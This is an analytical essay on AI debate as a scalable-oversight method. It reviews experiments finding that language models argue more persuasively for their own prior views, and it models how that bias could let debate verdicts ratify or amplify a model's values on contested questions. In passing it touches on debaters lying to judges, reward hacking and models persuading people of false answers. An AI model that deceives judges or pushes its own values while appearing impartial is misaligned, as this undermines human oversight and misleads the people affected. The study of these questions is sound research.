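# AI debate on contested value questions, and the pull of the model's own values

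## How AI debate works, and what changes when a question has no agreed answer

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise machines more capable than themselves. It is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check without help.

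Researchers have tested debate mostly on questions with known answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. But people also ask AI systems many contested questions, which have no agreed answer because informed people hold different values. Examples include whether someone should break the law to keep a promise, and whether a health service should pay for a few very costly treatments or many cheap ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that language models persuade a judge more often when they defend the side they already favour. This may help the judge reach the truth on factual questions, provided the model is usually right, but on contested questions the verdict may repeat views the model picked up in training while appearing impartial.

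### The game and its uses

Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when these are done well. In harder tasks, they cannot tell a good answer from a merely plausible one because the flaw is too subtle to spot, as in a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics they have never studied. Debate is meant for these harder tasks. One system gives an answer, a second is rewarded for pointing out the flaw, and the first is rewarded for showing what is wrong with the objection.

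The simplest version runs as follows:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to reward the most useful true statement.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

Experimenters vary almost every part of this. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees what the first has said before responding. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the earlier rounds, so neither gets the last word. In the 2018 design, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments assign the sides instead, so a debater may have to argue for an answer it would reject if asked directly. Irving and colleagues also wanted opponents of equal strength,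 and the easy way to get them is to have one model argue both sides. In such a same-model debate, both sides share whatever views the model acquired in training.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge is then in roughly the same position as anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. When experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse than with debate. In sessions with human consultants, many of the errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

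A verdict can settle a single question, but its larger purpose is to train the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning from AI feedback, shows how this works. One model plays both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solution. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times, and each role's reward is its share of the votes, so a solver that wins six of the eight gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training then makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Irving and colleagues note that, after training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the model's opening answer without running a debate. Whatever the verdicts rewarded can therefore reach the public as an ordinary reply.

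### The premise about lying

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test in each setting. In their first test, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that could not see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to its lie in advance.

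They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, a fast algorithm *H* that returns true or false replaces the human judge. Alone, *H* can settle only the questions it can answer directly, written *H*(*q*). If one system supplies an argument *x*, *H* can settle any question for which some checkable argument exists, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). If an opponent then replies with *y*, the first debater wins only if some argument survives every reply, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. With enough turns, perfect play can answer every question in the class PSPACE, which covers problems solvable in a reasonable amount of memory however long they take, so a judge of modest ability can in principle get correct answers to questions far too hard for it to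 settle alone.

The result depends on *H* being right about the statements where debates end, which is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic. On a question of value, though, *H* contains somebody's preferences, and perfect play would lead just as surely to a different answer if the judge had different preferences. The mathematics gives no reason to choose one such judge over another.

### The holiday example

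Irving and colleagues' first worked example is a matter of taste. Someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no argument left that could change the judge's mind.

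Anyone can look up how long a passport takes, but the answer matters only because the judge would rather go to Bali if the trip is possible. That preference doesn't come from any fact about passports. Irving and colleagues say that perfect play finds the best destination if the judge can rank pairs of destinations. Even a draw depends on that ranking. Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar to compare, and Bob could answer only by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge would accept as decisive.

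For a holiday, this is fine. The traveller asks the question, judges the debate and takes the trip, so the traveller's preferences are the ones that should count. If the judge is instead a stranger or another AI model, and the decision binds a whole country, the judge's ranking still settles the debate but lacks the authority that the traveller's had.

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues wonder whether argument could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and they list experiments on value judgement as future work. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that announced the idea, likewise calls for tests on value-laden questions with biased human judges. In both, the difficulty is bias, a mistaken starting point that a good debate might correct. That description fits racial discrimination in hiring well enough, but it fits poorly when two careful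 people weigh the same considerations differently, because neither has made a mistake that a debater could expose.

### How debate does when there is an answer

On questions with known answers, debate helps under conditions that researchers can now state fairly precisely. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, matched stronger debaters with weaker judges in five pairings, three on programming problems and two on visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge labelled it correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition the proposer defended its solution with no critic present. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three pairings and made no detectable difference on the other two. (The score, macro-F1, averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, which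 stops a judge from doing well by approving everything.)

Debate helped only in pairings where the critic, working alone, classified solutions better than the unaided judge, and where the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In one pairing where debate failed, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Where debate helped, nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

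Human judges can benefit too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed people debates about little-known scientific and technical developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy barely changed accuracy. AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

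All of these figures, and the condition that Elasky and colleagues identify, come from comparing verdicts with an answer key. A critic is "better than the judge" when it agrees with the key more often. A contested question has no answer key, so a critic can disagree with the judge but can't be better in this sense. The judge may still defer to it. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within about three points of the critic itself, which suggests that they largely adopted its assessments. This deference improved verdicts on code and puzzles, but on a question of value it would let the model make the decision.

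Debate may still help there, because most contested questions have factual parts. A debater can expose a false claim about what a treatment costs or how many patients it saves, much as Alice and Bob settled the passport question. That can change minds for good reasons, but it doesn't settle how much a year of one patient's life should count against small benefits to thousands of others.

### What a verdict on a value question could track

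Suppose two copies of a model debate the health service's choice, and the judge decides for the many cheap treatments. That verdict could track the model's prior view, meaning the answer it gives consistently when asked directly, before any debate. Calling this a view does not imply that models have beliefs as people do. The verdict could also track the judge's view, which comes from experience if the judge is a person and from its own training if the judge is an AI. Or it could track what patients and taxpayers, the people affected, would endorse after reflection.

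Debate's proponents wanted to find people's reflective view. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which Irving wrote with Amanda Askell, defines human values as roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and taking differences between groups into account. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described the goal as what a person would conclude after thinking very carefully for a very long time, considering the counterarguments and removing inconsistencies. No one can run that process, so he wanted a practical substitute for it. For the same reason, no one can check a debate's outcome against what the process would have produced.

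The three may coincide, and then little harm follows. But we can't tell from a single verdict for the cheap treatments why the judge reached it. The transcript could read the same whether patients and taxpayers would reach that conclusion on reflection, the debater on that side argued better because the side matched the model's prior view, or the judge leaned that way from the start.

Ratification is the name for a verdict that follows the model's prior view and adds no information about what people endorse. Write *M* for the model's prior view, *V* for the verdict and *E* for the answer that people would endorse on reflection. Debate merely ratifies when *V* follows *M* and

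P(*E* | *M*, *V*) = P(*E* | *M*),

so that someone who already knows the model's view learns nothing further about *E* from the verdict. Ratifying verdicts can still be welcome ones. If a model's view happened to match reflective opinion on 80% of questions, a debate that always returned the model's view would match on 80% as well. The developer could have skipped the debate and asked the model.

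Amplification is a process that makes the model's prior view stronger or more widespread. (Irving and colleagues use the same word for a different method, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones.) Suppose a model is asked the same question many times, and it picks the cheap treatments 60% of the time before training on verdicts and 90% of the time afterwards. The training has amplified its view. A single ratifying verdict that isn't used for training amplifies nothing, but thousands used as rewards might amplify the model's view.

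Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, can't show whether debate ratifies on a contested question, because there is no correct answer to match. Carro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 experiment that they cannot compute judge accuracy for this reason. Researchers could use survey results in place of correct answers, but the score would then measure agreement with the views of the people surveyed, mostly formed before any reflection, and would count everyone in the minority as mistaken.

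In the 2019 interview, Irving said that testing debate on normative questions requires "a source of truth", and he offered two ways to get one. Researchers can use a case where one aspect of the answer is beyond serious dispute. For example, two identical résumés should be treated the same whether the name at the top sounds white or black. Or researchers can find two experts who agree and have one of them argue the opposite. Both are sensible tests of whether a debater can mislead a judge, but they use questions that are not contested, at least not in the respect being tested. Where people disagree too much, Irving thought a debater should be able to win by arguing that nobody knows the answer yet, which assumes that the answer can wait.

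Later work has mostly kept to the same boundary. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, published a sketch of how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The sketch restricts the system to questions about AI research and excludes those that involve value judgements. A reader's comment on the sketch separates questions with a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, where people have to deliberate to discover what they want. Debate was designed for the first kind. Kenton and colleagues, whose results all come from mathematics, warn that without an "objective truth anchor" an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that merely persuade or flatter. Researchers can still count who wins such debates and check whether the winner changes when they swap the sides, the debaters or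 the judge.

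## The experiment on whether models argue better for what they believe

In 2025, Carro and colleagues recorded where four language models stood on 145 questions and had the models debate both sides of each one. They then compared each model's results when it argued for its prior view (its aligned side) with its results when it argued against that view (its misaligned side).

The experiment was designed to test debate's premise about lying on questions where nobody can check the answer. Earlier experiments used questions with known answers and treated the debater assigned the wrong answer as the liar. But a debater who defends a false claim is lying only if it believes the claim is false. Researchers can therefore study debaters arguing against their own views even on questions with no agreed answer, provided they know what those views are.

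### Measuring the models' views

The researchers began with 300 questions. Most came from MoralChoice, a collection of dilemmas built to study the moral views of language models. Others came from sources such as BeRDS, whose questions mostly ask for predictions or opinions. In one dilemma, a scientist realises that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction, and must decide whether to keep working on it.

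Each model had to say what it would do in at most 50 words, and the instructions ruled out neutral replies. The researchers repeated and reworded the questions to see whether the answer held. They measured its stability with marginal action entropy. For each question they sorted a model's replies into three groups, one for each answer and one for refusals, and computed

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of replies in group *i*. Six identical replies give 0. One stray reply in six gives 0.45, a four–two split gives 0.64, and an even spread over the three groups gives the maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Over six replies per question the four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021, so each wavered on only a handful of questions.

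The experiment used only the 145 questions that the models answered consistently. This filter was necessary because a model without a stable answer has no aligned side. But it removed more than half the questions, and the ones models answer inconsistently may well be the ones people find hardest too.

A model can also give stable answers without holding a strong view. If it leaned slightly the same way every time, it would look perfectly consistent on the entropy measure. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), a study of how models give advice, found that when models had to choose on the same policy questions, one called Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. Carro and colleagues call their own method of assessing beliefs relatively weak. They also note that one proposed standard for beliefs in language models includes accuracy, which nobody can check on questions like these.

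They then grouped the 145 questions by the principle the models put first, such as not killing, not deceiving or not breaking promises. They found eleven principles, and divided each group further by what the principle was competing with. Each group has a single favoured principle for all four models, which suggests that the models mostly agreed.

Many of the questions are hardly contested. The published examples include a judge offered a large bribe, a personal trainer tempted to invent certifications, and a shopper who could make a joke about a stranger's height. Few people would defend taking the bribe, so that side is hard for a debater to argue whatever its own view. Other examples are closer to real disagreements, such as one in which a doctor can perform a life-saving operation that the patient's insurance won't cover, but only if the doctor pays for the supplies.

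### Running the debates

The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, judged the debates. Each of the six possible pairs debated every question twice so that both models argued both sides. This produced 1,740 debates in each of two formats, simultaneous and sequential.

Each debate lasted three rounds. Debaters were instructed to combine logic with persuasive rhetoric, attack the opponent's reasoning and never concede. Their instructions could also include a description of the judge, because another part of the experiment tested whether models would choose a side to please a judge who disagreed with them. Haiku's instructions, which did not include this description, were to reason step by step and then state which stance was right.

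Haiku judged every simultaneous debate twice, with the order of presentation reversed, so each pairing produced four verdicts per question. Reversing the transcript of a sequential debate would put the second speaker's replies before the arguments they answer, so the researchers changed who opened instead and got two verdicts per pairing per question.

The researchers also ran consultancies, in which Haiku asked a consultant two rounds of questions before deciding. The consultant either chose its side or was assigned one.

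### Turning verdicts into ratings

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. For debaters *D*₁ and *D*₂, judge *J* and *N* questions,

ω₁(*D*₁, *D*₂, *J*) = (1/*N*) Σ **1**{*J* picks *D*₁'s answer to question *i*},

where **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Averaging this over both assignments of sides stops a debater from looking persuasive because it happened to get the easier side.

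To combine all the pairings, Carro and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess players will recognise. Each debater gets a rating *E*, and the difference between two ratings predicts who wins:

p(*D*₁ beats *D*₂) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

When two sides have equal ratings, each is predicted to win half the time. A side with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 64% of the time, and a side with a 200-point lead 76%. The researchers chose the ratings whose predictions came closest to the actual results.

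| Debater | Simultaneous rating | Sequential rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +110.7 | +107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +12.9 | +6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

In the simultaneous debates, o3 leads Gemini by 199 points. A lead of that size predicts that o3 wins 1 / (1 + 10^(−199/400)), or about 76%, of their debates, and it won 80%. The predictions for the other five pairings are within about three percentage points of the results, so a single rating per model summarises these debates well.

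To study prior views, the researchers then treated each model as two players. One o3 argued only its aligned side and the other only its misaligned side, and the same went for the other three models. They fitted the ratings again with these eight players. The chance that one model on its aligned side beats another on its misaligned side is then

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ᴹ − *E*₁ᴬ)/400)),

with A for aligned and M for misaligned.

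### Results by side

In the simultaneous debates, all four models had higher ratings when they argued for the side that matched their prior view. Ratings for Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 rose substantially on that side, while ratings for GPT-4o and Gemini fell sharply on the opposing side.

In the sequential debates, the models also did better on the side aligned with their beliefs, but the size of the gap varied. It was fairly small for o3 and Gemini and much larger for GPT-4o. Claude and o3 were almost level on their aligned sides, so Claude's much lower overall rating came from its debates on the misaligned side. Weaker debaters did not always have more trouble arguing against their beliefs, since o3 was the strongest debater and Gemini one of the weakest, and both had small gaps.

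Consultants also won more often on their aligned side, whether they had chosen it or the researchers had assigned it. The effect was largest for o3 and weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini. Since a consultant has no opponent, its advantage can't come entirely from facing a rival who argues insincerely.

The main evidence that the gap is real is that it appears in all four models, and in consultancy as well as debate. Spinelli and Carro's short summary of the work, *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?*, calls the increase in persuasiveness significant. But the tests described for the win rates and ratings check whether some models beat others more often than chance would allow, which they clearly do (p < 10⁻¹⁶ for the ratings as a whole). Those tests don't show how precisely the experiment measured the difference between a model's own two ratings.

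The gap does not by itself establish a sincerity advantage, meaning the extra chance of winning that a debater gains from arguing its aligned side, with the side and the judge held fixed. If all four models favour the same answer, that answer is the aligned side in every debate, and it might win because it is easier to defend or because Haiku favours it too.

### The second speaker's advantage

In the sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker. Each pairing had 290 debates, so an unbiased judge should give the second speaker about 145 wins, and even 160 would be unusual. The second speaker won far more than chance would explain in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini.

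The second speaker may do better because it can answer the first, which has already committed to an argument. But each pairing debated a question only twice, and the researchers swapped both the sides and the opening speaker, so the same answer went first both times. For example, if o3 opened for breaking the promise and GPT-4o replied for keeping it, GPT-4o opened the return debate by arguing for breaking it. Part of the apparent order effect could therefore come from the answers themselves, unless the stronger answers went first about as often as they went second across questions.

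Ties are ambiguous in the same way. Six pairings on 145 questions make 870 contests of two debates each, and one debater won both debates in only 358 of them. In the other 512, each debater won once, so the same answer, defended from the same place in the speaking order, won both times whichever model argued for it.

The simultaneous format avoids the problem because neither debater replies to the other within a round and the judge sees both orders of presentation. Carro and colleagues used it throughout their 2026 follow-up for this reason. The aligned side also did better in the simultaneous debates, so speaking order can't explain its advantage there.

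### Better-rated arguments on the misaligned side

The strangest result came from a second AI judge, GPT-5-chat. Carro and colleagues gave it pairs of opposing arguments by the same model, one for the side that matched the model's prior view and one for the side that didn't. For each question, they drew three arguments from each side, one per round. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which model had written the arguments or what that model's prior view was. It judged which argument was clearer, which was more relevant to the topic and which had better evidence.

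For all four models, the evaluator preferred the misaligned arguments, those the models made against their prior view, on each of these criteria (p < 0.0001). This held for arguments from both debate formats and from consultancy. When asked which argument was less attacking, the evaluator picked the misaligned one 46% of the time in the reported test. Models arguing against their prior view gave more examples and attacked their opponent more, but they lost more debates.

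Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human liars. Lying takes mental effort, and liars often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader may mistake for quality. The researchers add that practice makes lying easier for people and that nobody knows whether any of this applies to AI systems. The comparison may not fit this experiment, because both sides had a word limit that left little room for longer stories.

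A simpler explanation is that the two judges were different models doing different tasks. GPT-5-chat compared single arguments on named qualities, while Haiku read a whole debate and decided which stance was right. A reader can find the case for accepting a bribe clear, relevant and full of examples and still conclude that the bribe should be refused. Running both tasks with the same model would show how much of the paradox remains.

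Whatever the cause, scoring arguments for clarity and evidence may not reveal the aligned side's advantage. In this experiment, those scores favored the opposing side.

### Evidence from later experiments

The paper's stated limitations include having no human judges and using debaters that were not much more capable than the judge. Debate is meant for cases where that gap is large.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with models from 2026. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested newer debaters, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on code, logic and mathematics. In the 2026 follow-up, Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of factual questions, and recorded the judges' prior views instead of the debaters'.

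In that follow-up, the researchers required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted its side, because they expected that debaters trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words. If debaters in the 2025 experiment drifted in this way despite the ban on conceding, some of them lost on the misaligned side because they did not fully argue for it.

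*The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (Bilgin, Sami and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of belief. The researchers used 46 professional-ethics cases and fixed the side that the persuading model argued. They wrote a belief into its instructions, at low or high strength, that either supported or contradicted that side. The persuader argued for four rounds with another copy of the same model, which started strongly convinced of the opposite side.

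In all three models tested (Llama-3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini), persuaders did better with a supporting belief, and a strong one helped more than a weak one. A strong contradicting belief made persuasion less effective than a weak one in Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, but not in Phi-4. Because the persuaders' side stayed the same, the strength of that side can't explain the difference. But the beliefs were assigned by a sentence in the instructions, which is a poor substitute for a view acquired in training. A model told to believe one thing and argue another has also received conflicting instructions, which might weaken its arguments for reasons unrelated to sincerity.

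Human listeners show a similar asymmetry, at least on one topic. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Participants rated their opinion on an 11-point scale before and after, and a control group recorded their views without talking to the model. Relative to the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model argued that side, but only 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued the opposite. When the model had no assigned stance, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", which suggests that it favoured that side by default.

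If assigning a stance moves people 0.67 points towards that stance, and every conversation also moves them 0.29 points towards "not far enough", the two effects add up to the results for both assigned stances. The 0.29-point shift is also close to the 0.37 points seen when no stance was assigned. It might come from the model's prior view, or from a difference in how many good arguments each side has. Frantzi and colleagues accept that persuasive arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

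Their transcripts don't match the argument-quality paradox. GPT-4o introduced evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued its default side and in 88% when it argued the other. On the other side it also hedged and changed the subject more, and it engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of the participants who disagreed with it. The instructions may explain some of this, because GPT-4o had to maintain its stance only if it was tenable, whereas the 2025 debaters were told never to concede. Participants rated the two sides about equally persuasive, even though one had changed their views much more.

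The advantage can disappear on factual questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.5 argued for true or false answers to questions about physics, probability and logic. In the last conversation of the first experiment, it persuaded students 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference well within chance. Across four experiments, true answers were more persuasive only when participants were already confident in their own answer. In one of these experiments, human persuaders did no better arguing for the answer they had first given than arguing against it.

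This result casts doubt on the idea that insincere arguments are generally weaker, since GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked and so was presumably arguing against its own answer in the false cases. It casts less doubt on debate, because the students heard from no opponent who could point out the mistake.

### Two ways to read the result

Carro and colleagues take their findings as support for debate's premise about lying, since models did worse when defending positions they would have rejected if asked directly. The researchers suggest telling human judges that models argue better for what they believe, so that the judges' verdicts become a better training signal and the resulting systems more truthful.

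For factual questions the argument works if the model is usually right. Take a same-model debate in which the aligned side wins with probability *s*, and let *q* be the probability that the model's prior view is correct. If *s* is the same whether or not the model is right, the correct answer wins with probability

*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) = ½ + 2(*q* − ½)(*s* − ½).

A 100-point gap between the aligned and misaligned ratings gives *s* = 0.64, meaning that the side the model believes wins 64% of debates. If the model is right 90% of the time, the correct answer wins 61% of debates. That falls to 50% if the model is right half the time, and to 44% if it is right 30% of the time. The advantage of arguing for what it believes therefore helps the correct answer only when the model is right more than half the time, and helps more as the model's accuracy rises.

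On a contested question there is no *q*. The aligned side still wins 64% of the time, but the advantage goes to whatever answer the model happened to pick up in training. The 2025 debaters, for instance, tended to prioritize science, innovation and technology on questions about the future or matters of opinion. Plenty of thoughtful people have other priorities, and a debater arguing for those would start at a disadvantage. Newer models are not neutral on such matters either. *Advising or Convincing?* found that models pushed their own view hardest on moral scenarios and least on public policy, and the order was stable across models.

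Training may give a model its views and also make it worse at arguing against them. Carro and colleagues point out that developers had trained the models used as debaters to be honest, among other things, and a model trained this way may argue badly for claims it would reject. This is helpful when the rejected claim is false. But suppose one developer's model favours funding many cheap treatments and another's favours a few costly ones, and each model debates a copy of itself about what the health service should fund. If both models argue better for the view they favour, the two debates will tend to reach opposite verdicts, even though the patients, the costs and the public's wishes are the same.

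## Other explanations for the advantage, and how to tell them apart

The two developers' models would tend towards opposite verdicts only if agreeing with a side makes a model argue better for it. But an easier side or a sympathetic judge could also explain why every model in the 2025 experiment was rated higher on its aligned side, even if all four argued every side equally well.

### Easy sides and friendly judges

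In one of the study's sample questions, a student taking an online exam could search the internet for answers and get a better grade. A debater assigned to defend searching might say that other students do it, or that the exam only tests memory. Its opponent can appeal to honesty, fairness to classmates and the risk of getting caught. Even a model that sincerely approved of cheating would probably lose this debate to an equally good opponent.

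The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may not be neutral either. It was instructed to decide both which debater was more convincing and which stance was right. If its own values oppose cheating, it could find the defence of cheating more convincing and still vote for the other side.

Carro and colleagues had models swap sides in the simultaneous debates because some stances may be easier to defend, particularly in dilemmas with little ambiguity. But the swap can't separate the effect of a model's view from the strength of the side it defends. If both models think the student should not cheat, honesty is the aligned side both before and after the swap.

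In the sequential debates, the models did not always swap sides. Each model in turn chose an answer to defend, and its opponent took the other. If both models chose the same answer, they swapped sides for the second debate, but if they chose different answers, they argued the same sides again. When models that kept their sides tied, each answer had won once, so the 512 ties may overstate how often the same answer won regardless of which model defended it.

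Consultancy has the same problem. A judge that is against cheating will tend to accept a consultant's case for honesty and reject one for cheating. A consultant that is also against cheating will therefore look more persuasive when it argues for its own position.

### How contested the questions were

Of the original 300 questions, 200 were MoralChoice dilemmas, some ambiguous and some not. Another 50 came from BeRDS and 50 from MoCa, a set of moral and causal stories taken from cognitive science papers. The consistency filter probably kept a larger share of the questions with an obvious answer, but Carro and colleagues don't report how many of the 145 remaining questions were low-ambiguity dilemmas.

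The paper prints eleven sample dilemmas, one for each principle. On a rough reading, five have a side that almost nobody would seriously defend. These five involve a bribe, invented certifications, a joke about a stranger's height, cheating in an exam, and switching off every privacy setting on a social network to make money from the data. Another is about whether a guest should complain about the food at a friend's party, which is more trivial than contested.

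A few of the eleven examples would divide thoughtful people. In one, the police hire a doctor to castrate a sex offender. In another, a teacher sees a student cheating in an exam, knows that the student has had a hard time, and must decide whether to ignore the cheating. The teacher's duty conflicts with compassion, and people could defend either choice in good faith. The examples were picked to illustrate eleven principles, so they can't show what share of the 145 questions were like this.

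It would also help to know how often the four models agreed, but the paper doesn't report this. The paper groups the questions by the principle the models favoured, which suggests that the models agreed on most of them. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted.

This agreement matters because an aligned debater meets a misaligned one only when the two models favour the same answer. If o3 favours one answer and GPT-4o the other, either both argue for what they believe or both argue against it. Only debates between an aligned and a misaligned debater can reveal a gap between the aligned and misaligned ratings, and in all such debates on a given question, the aligned debater defends the same answer. The gap therefore combines the sincerity advantage, the strength of the side and the judge's lean. For the same reason, when Haiku keeps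 choosing the same answer to a question whoever is arguing, that consistency can't be attributed to the judge's lean alone.

### Separating the effects

A simple model shows what it would take to pull these apart. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Carro and colleagues or any other published study. Call the two answers A and B, and suppose for now that the debaters are equally skilled. Then

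log-odds that A wins = *t* + *d*(*a* − *b*).

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when the sides are level and positive when A is ahead. The term *t* is side strength plus judge lean, measured in A's favour, and *d* is the sincerity advantage. The variable *a* is 1 if the debater arguing for A sincerely favours A and 0 otherwise, and *b* is defined the same way for B.

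If both debaters favour A, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the log-odds are *t* + *d* whichever side each debater argues. If both favour B, the log-odds are *t* − *d*. If they disagree, *a* and *b* are either both 1 or both 0, so *d* cancels and the log-odds are *t*.

Suppose two models debate whether the health service should fund many cheap treatments, option A, or the alternative, B. When both models favour A, A wins 70% of the time. When two models that both favour B debate the same question before the same judge, A wins 55% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85 and ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Half their difference gives *d* ≈ 0.32, and their midpoint gives *t* ≈ 0.52. This value of *t* means that A would win about 63% of debates without the sincerity advantage.

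| Views of the two debaters | Log-odds that A wins | A's win rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both favour A | *t* + *d* | 70% |
| One favours each side | *t* | 63% |
| Both favour B | *t* − *d* | 55% |

A 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 147 Elo points between the aligned and misaligned sides. In this example, sincerity accounts for 56 of those points, and the side and the judge account for the other 91. Someone who saw only the debates between the two A-favouring models could easily attribute all of A's lead to sincerity.

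The same approach can split *t* into the judge's lean and the strength of the side. If the judge picks A 60% of the time without any debate, its lean is ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41. The remaining 0.12 or so is the strength of the side, at least as measured by this judge's response to the arguments.

Carro and colleagues may already have the debates needed to estimate *d*, because every model debated every other model on every question. If two models favour A on a question and two favour B, the six pairings include one pair that favours A, one that favours B and four mixed pairs. A three-to-one split also works, because three pairs share the majority view and three are mixed, and the difference between those groups is *d*. When all four models agree, every pairing gives *t* + *d*, and more debates between the same models can't separate *t* from *d*. The data are public, according to the paper, so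 anyone could try this if the models disagreed on enough questions.

Such an analysis would have to account for differences in skill between debaters. A skill difference adds to A's log-odds under one assignment of sides and subtracts the same amount under the other, so averaging the log-odds over the two assignments removes it. The analysis would also have to compare pairs only within the same question, because the sides may differ greatly in strength between a question where pairs favour A and another where pairs favour B.

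A harder problem is that sincerity might help one side more than the other. For example, A-believers might gain much more from arguing for A than B-believers gain from arguing for B. If so, A would win more often in mixed pairs when both debaters are sincere than when neither is. Under the simple model, A would win equally often in both cases.

Estimating *d* also takes a fair amount of data. With 100 independent debates for each of the two like-minded pairs in the example, the 95% confidence interval for *d* would run from about 0.03 to 0.61. Repeated debates on one question between the same two models may be very similar, in which case 100 of them would provide less information than 100 independent debates.

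Questions with an obvious answer add little to this estimate. If *t* is 4, as it might be for the bribe, a sincerity advantage of 0.32 raises A's win rate from 98.2% to 98.7%. On an evenly balanced question, it raises the rate from 50% to 58%. A dataset full of easy dilemmas could therefore show a large gap between aligned and misaligned sides while giving almost no information about sincerity. If sincerity does help, it will change verdicts most often on closely balanced questions.

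### Why the advantage never cancels in same-model debate

Two copies of one model share a view, so their debates always give *t* + *d* or *t* − *d*, depending on which answer the model favours. Swapping sides makes no difference because the copies are interchangeable, and repeating the debate would only measure the same combination more precisely. An observer with only one model therefore can't tell from its win rates how much of the result is due to sincerity.

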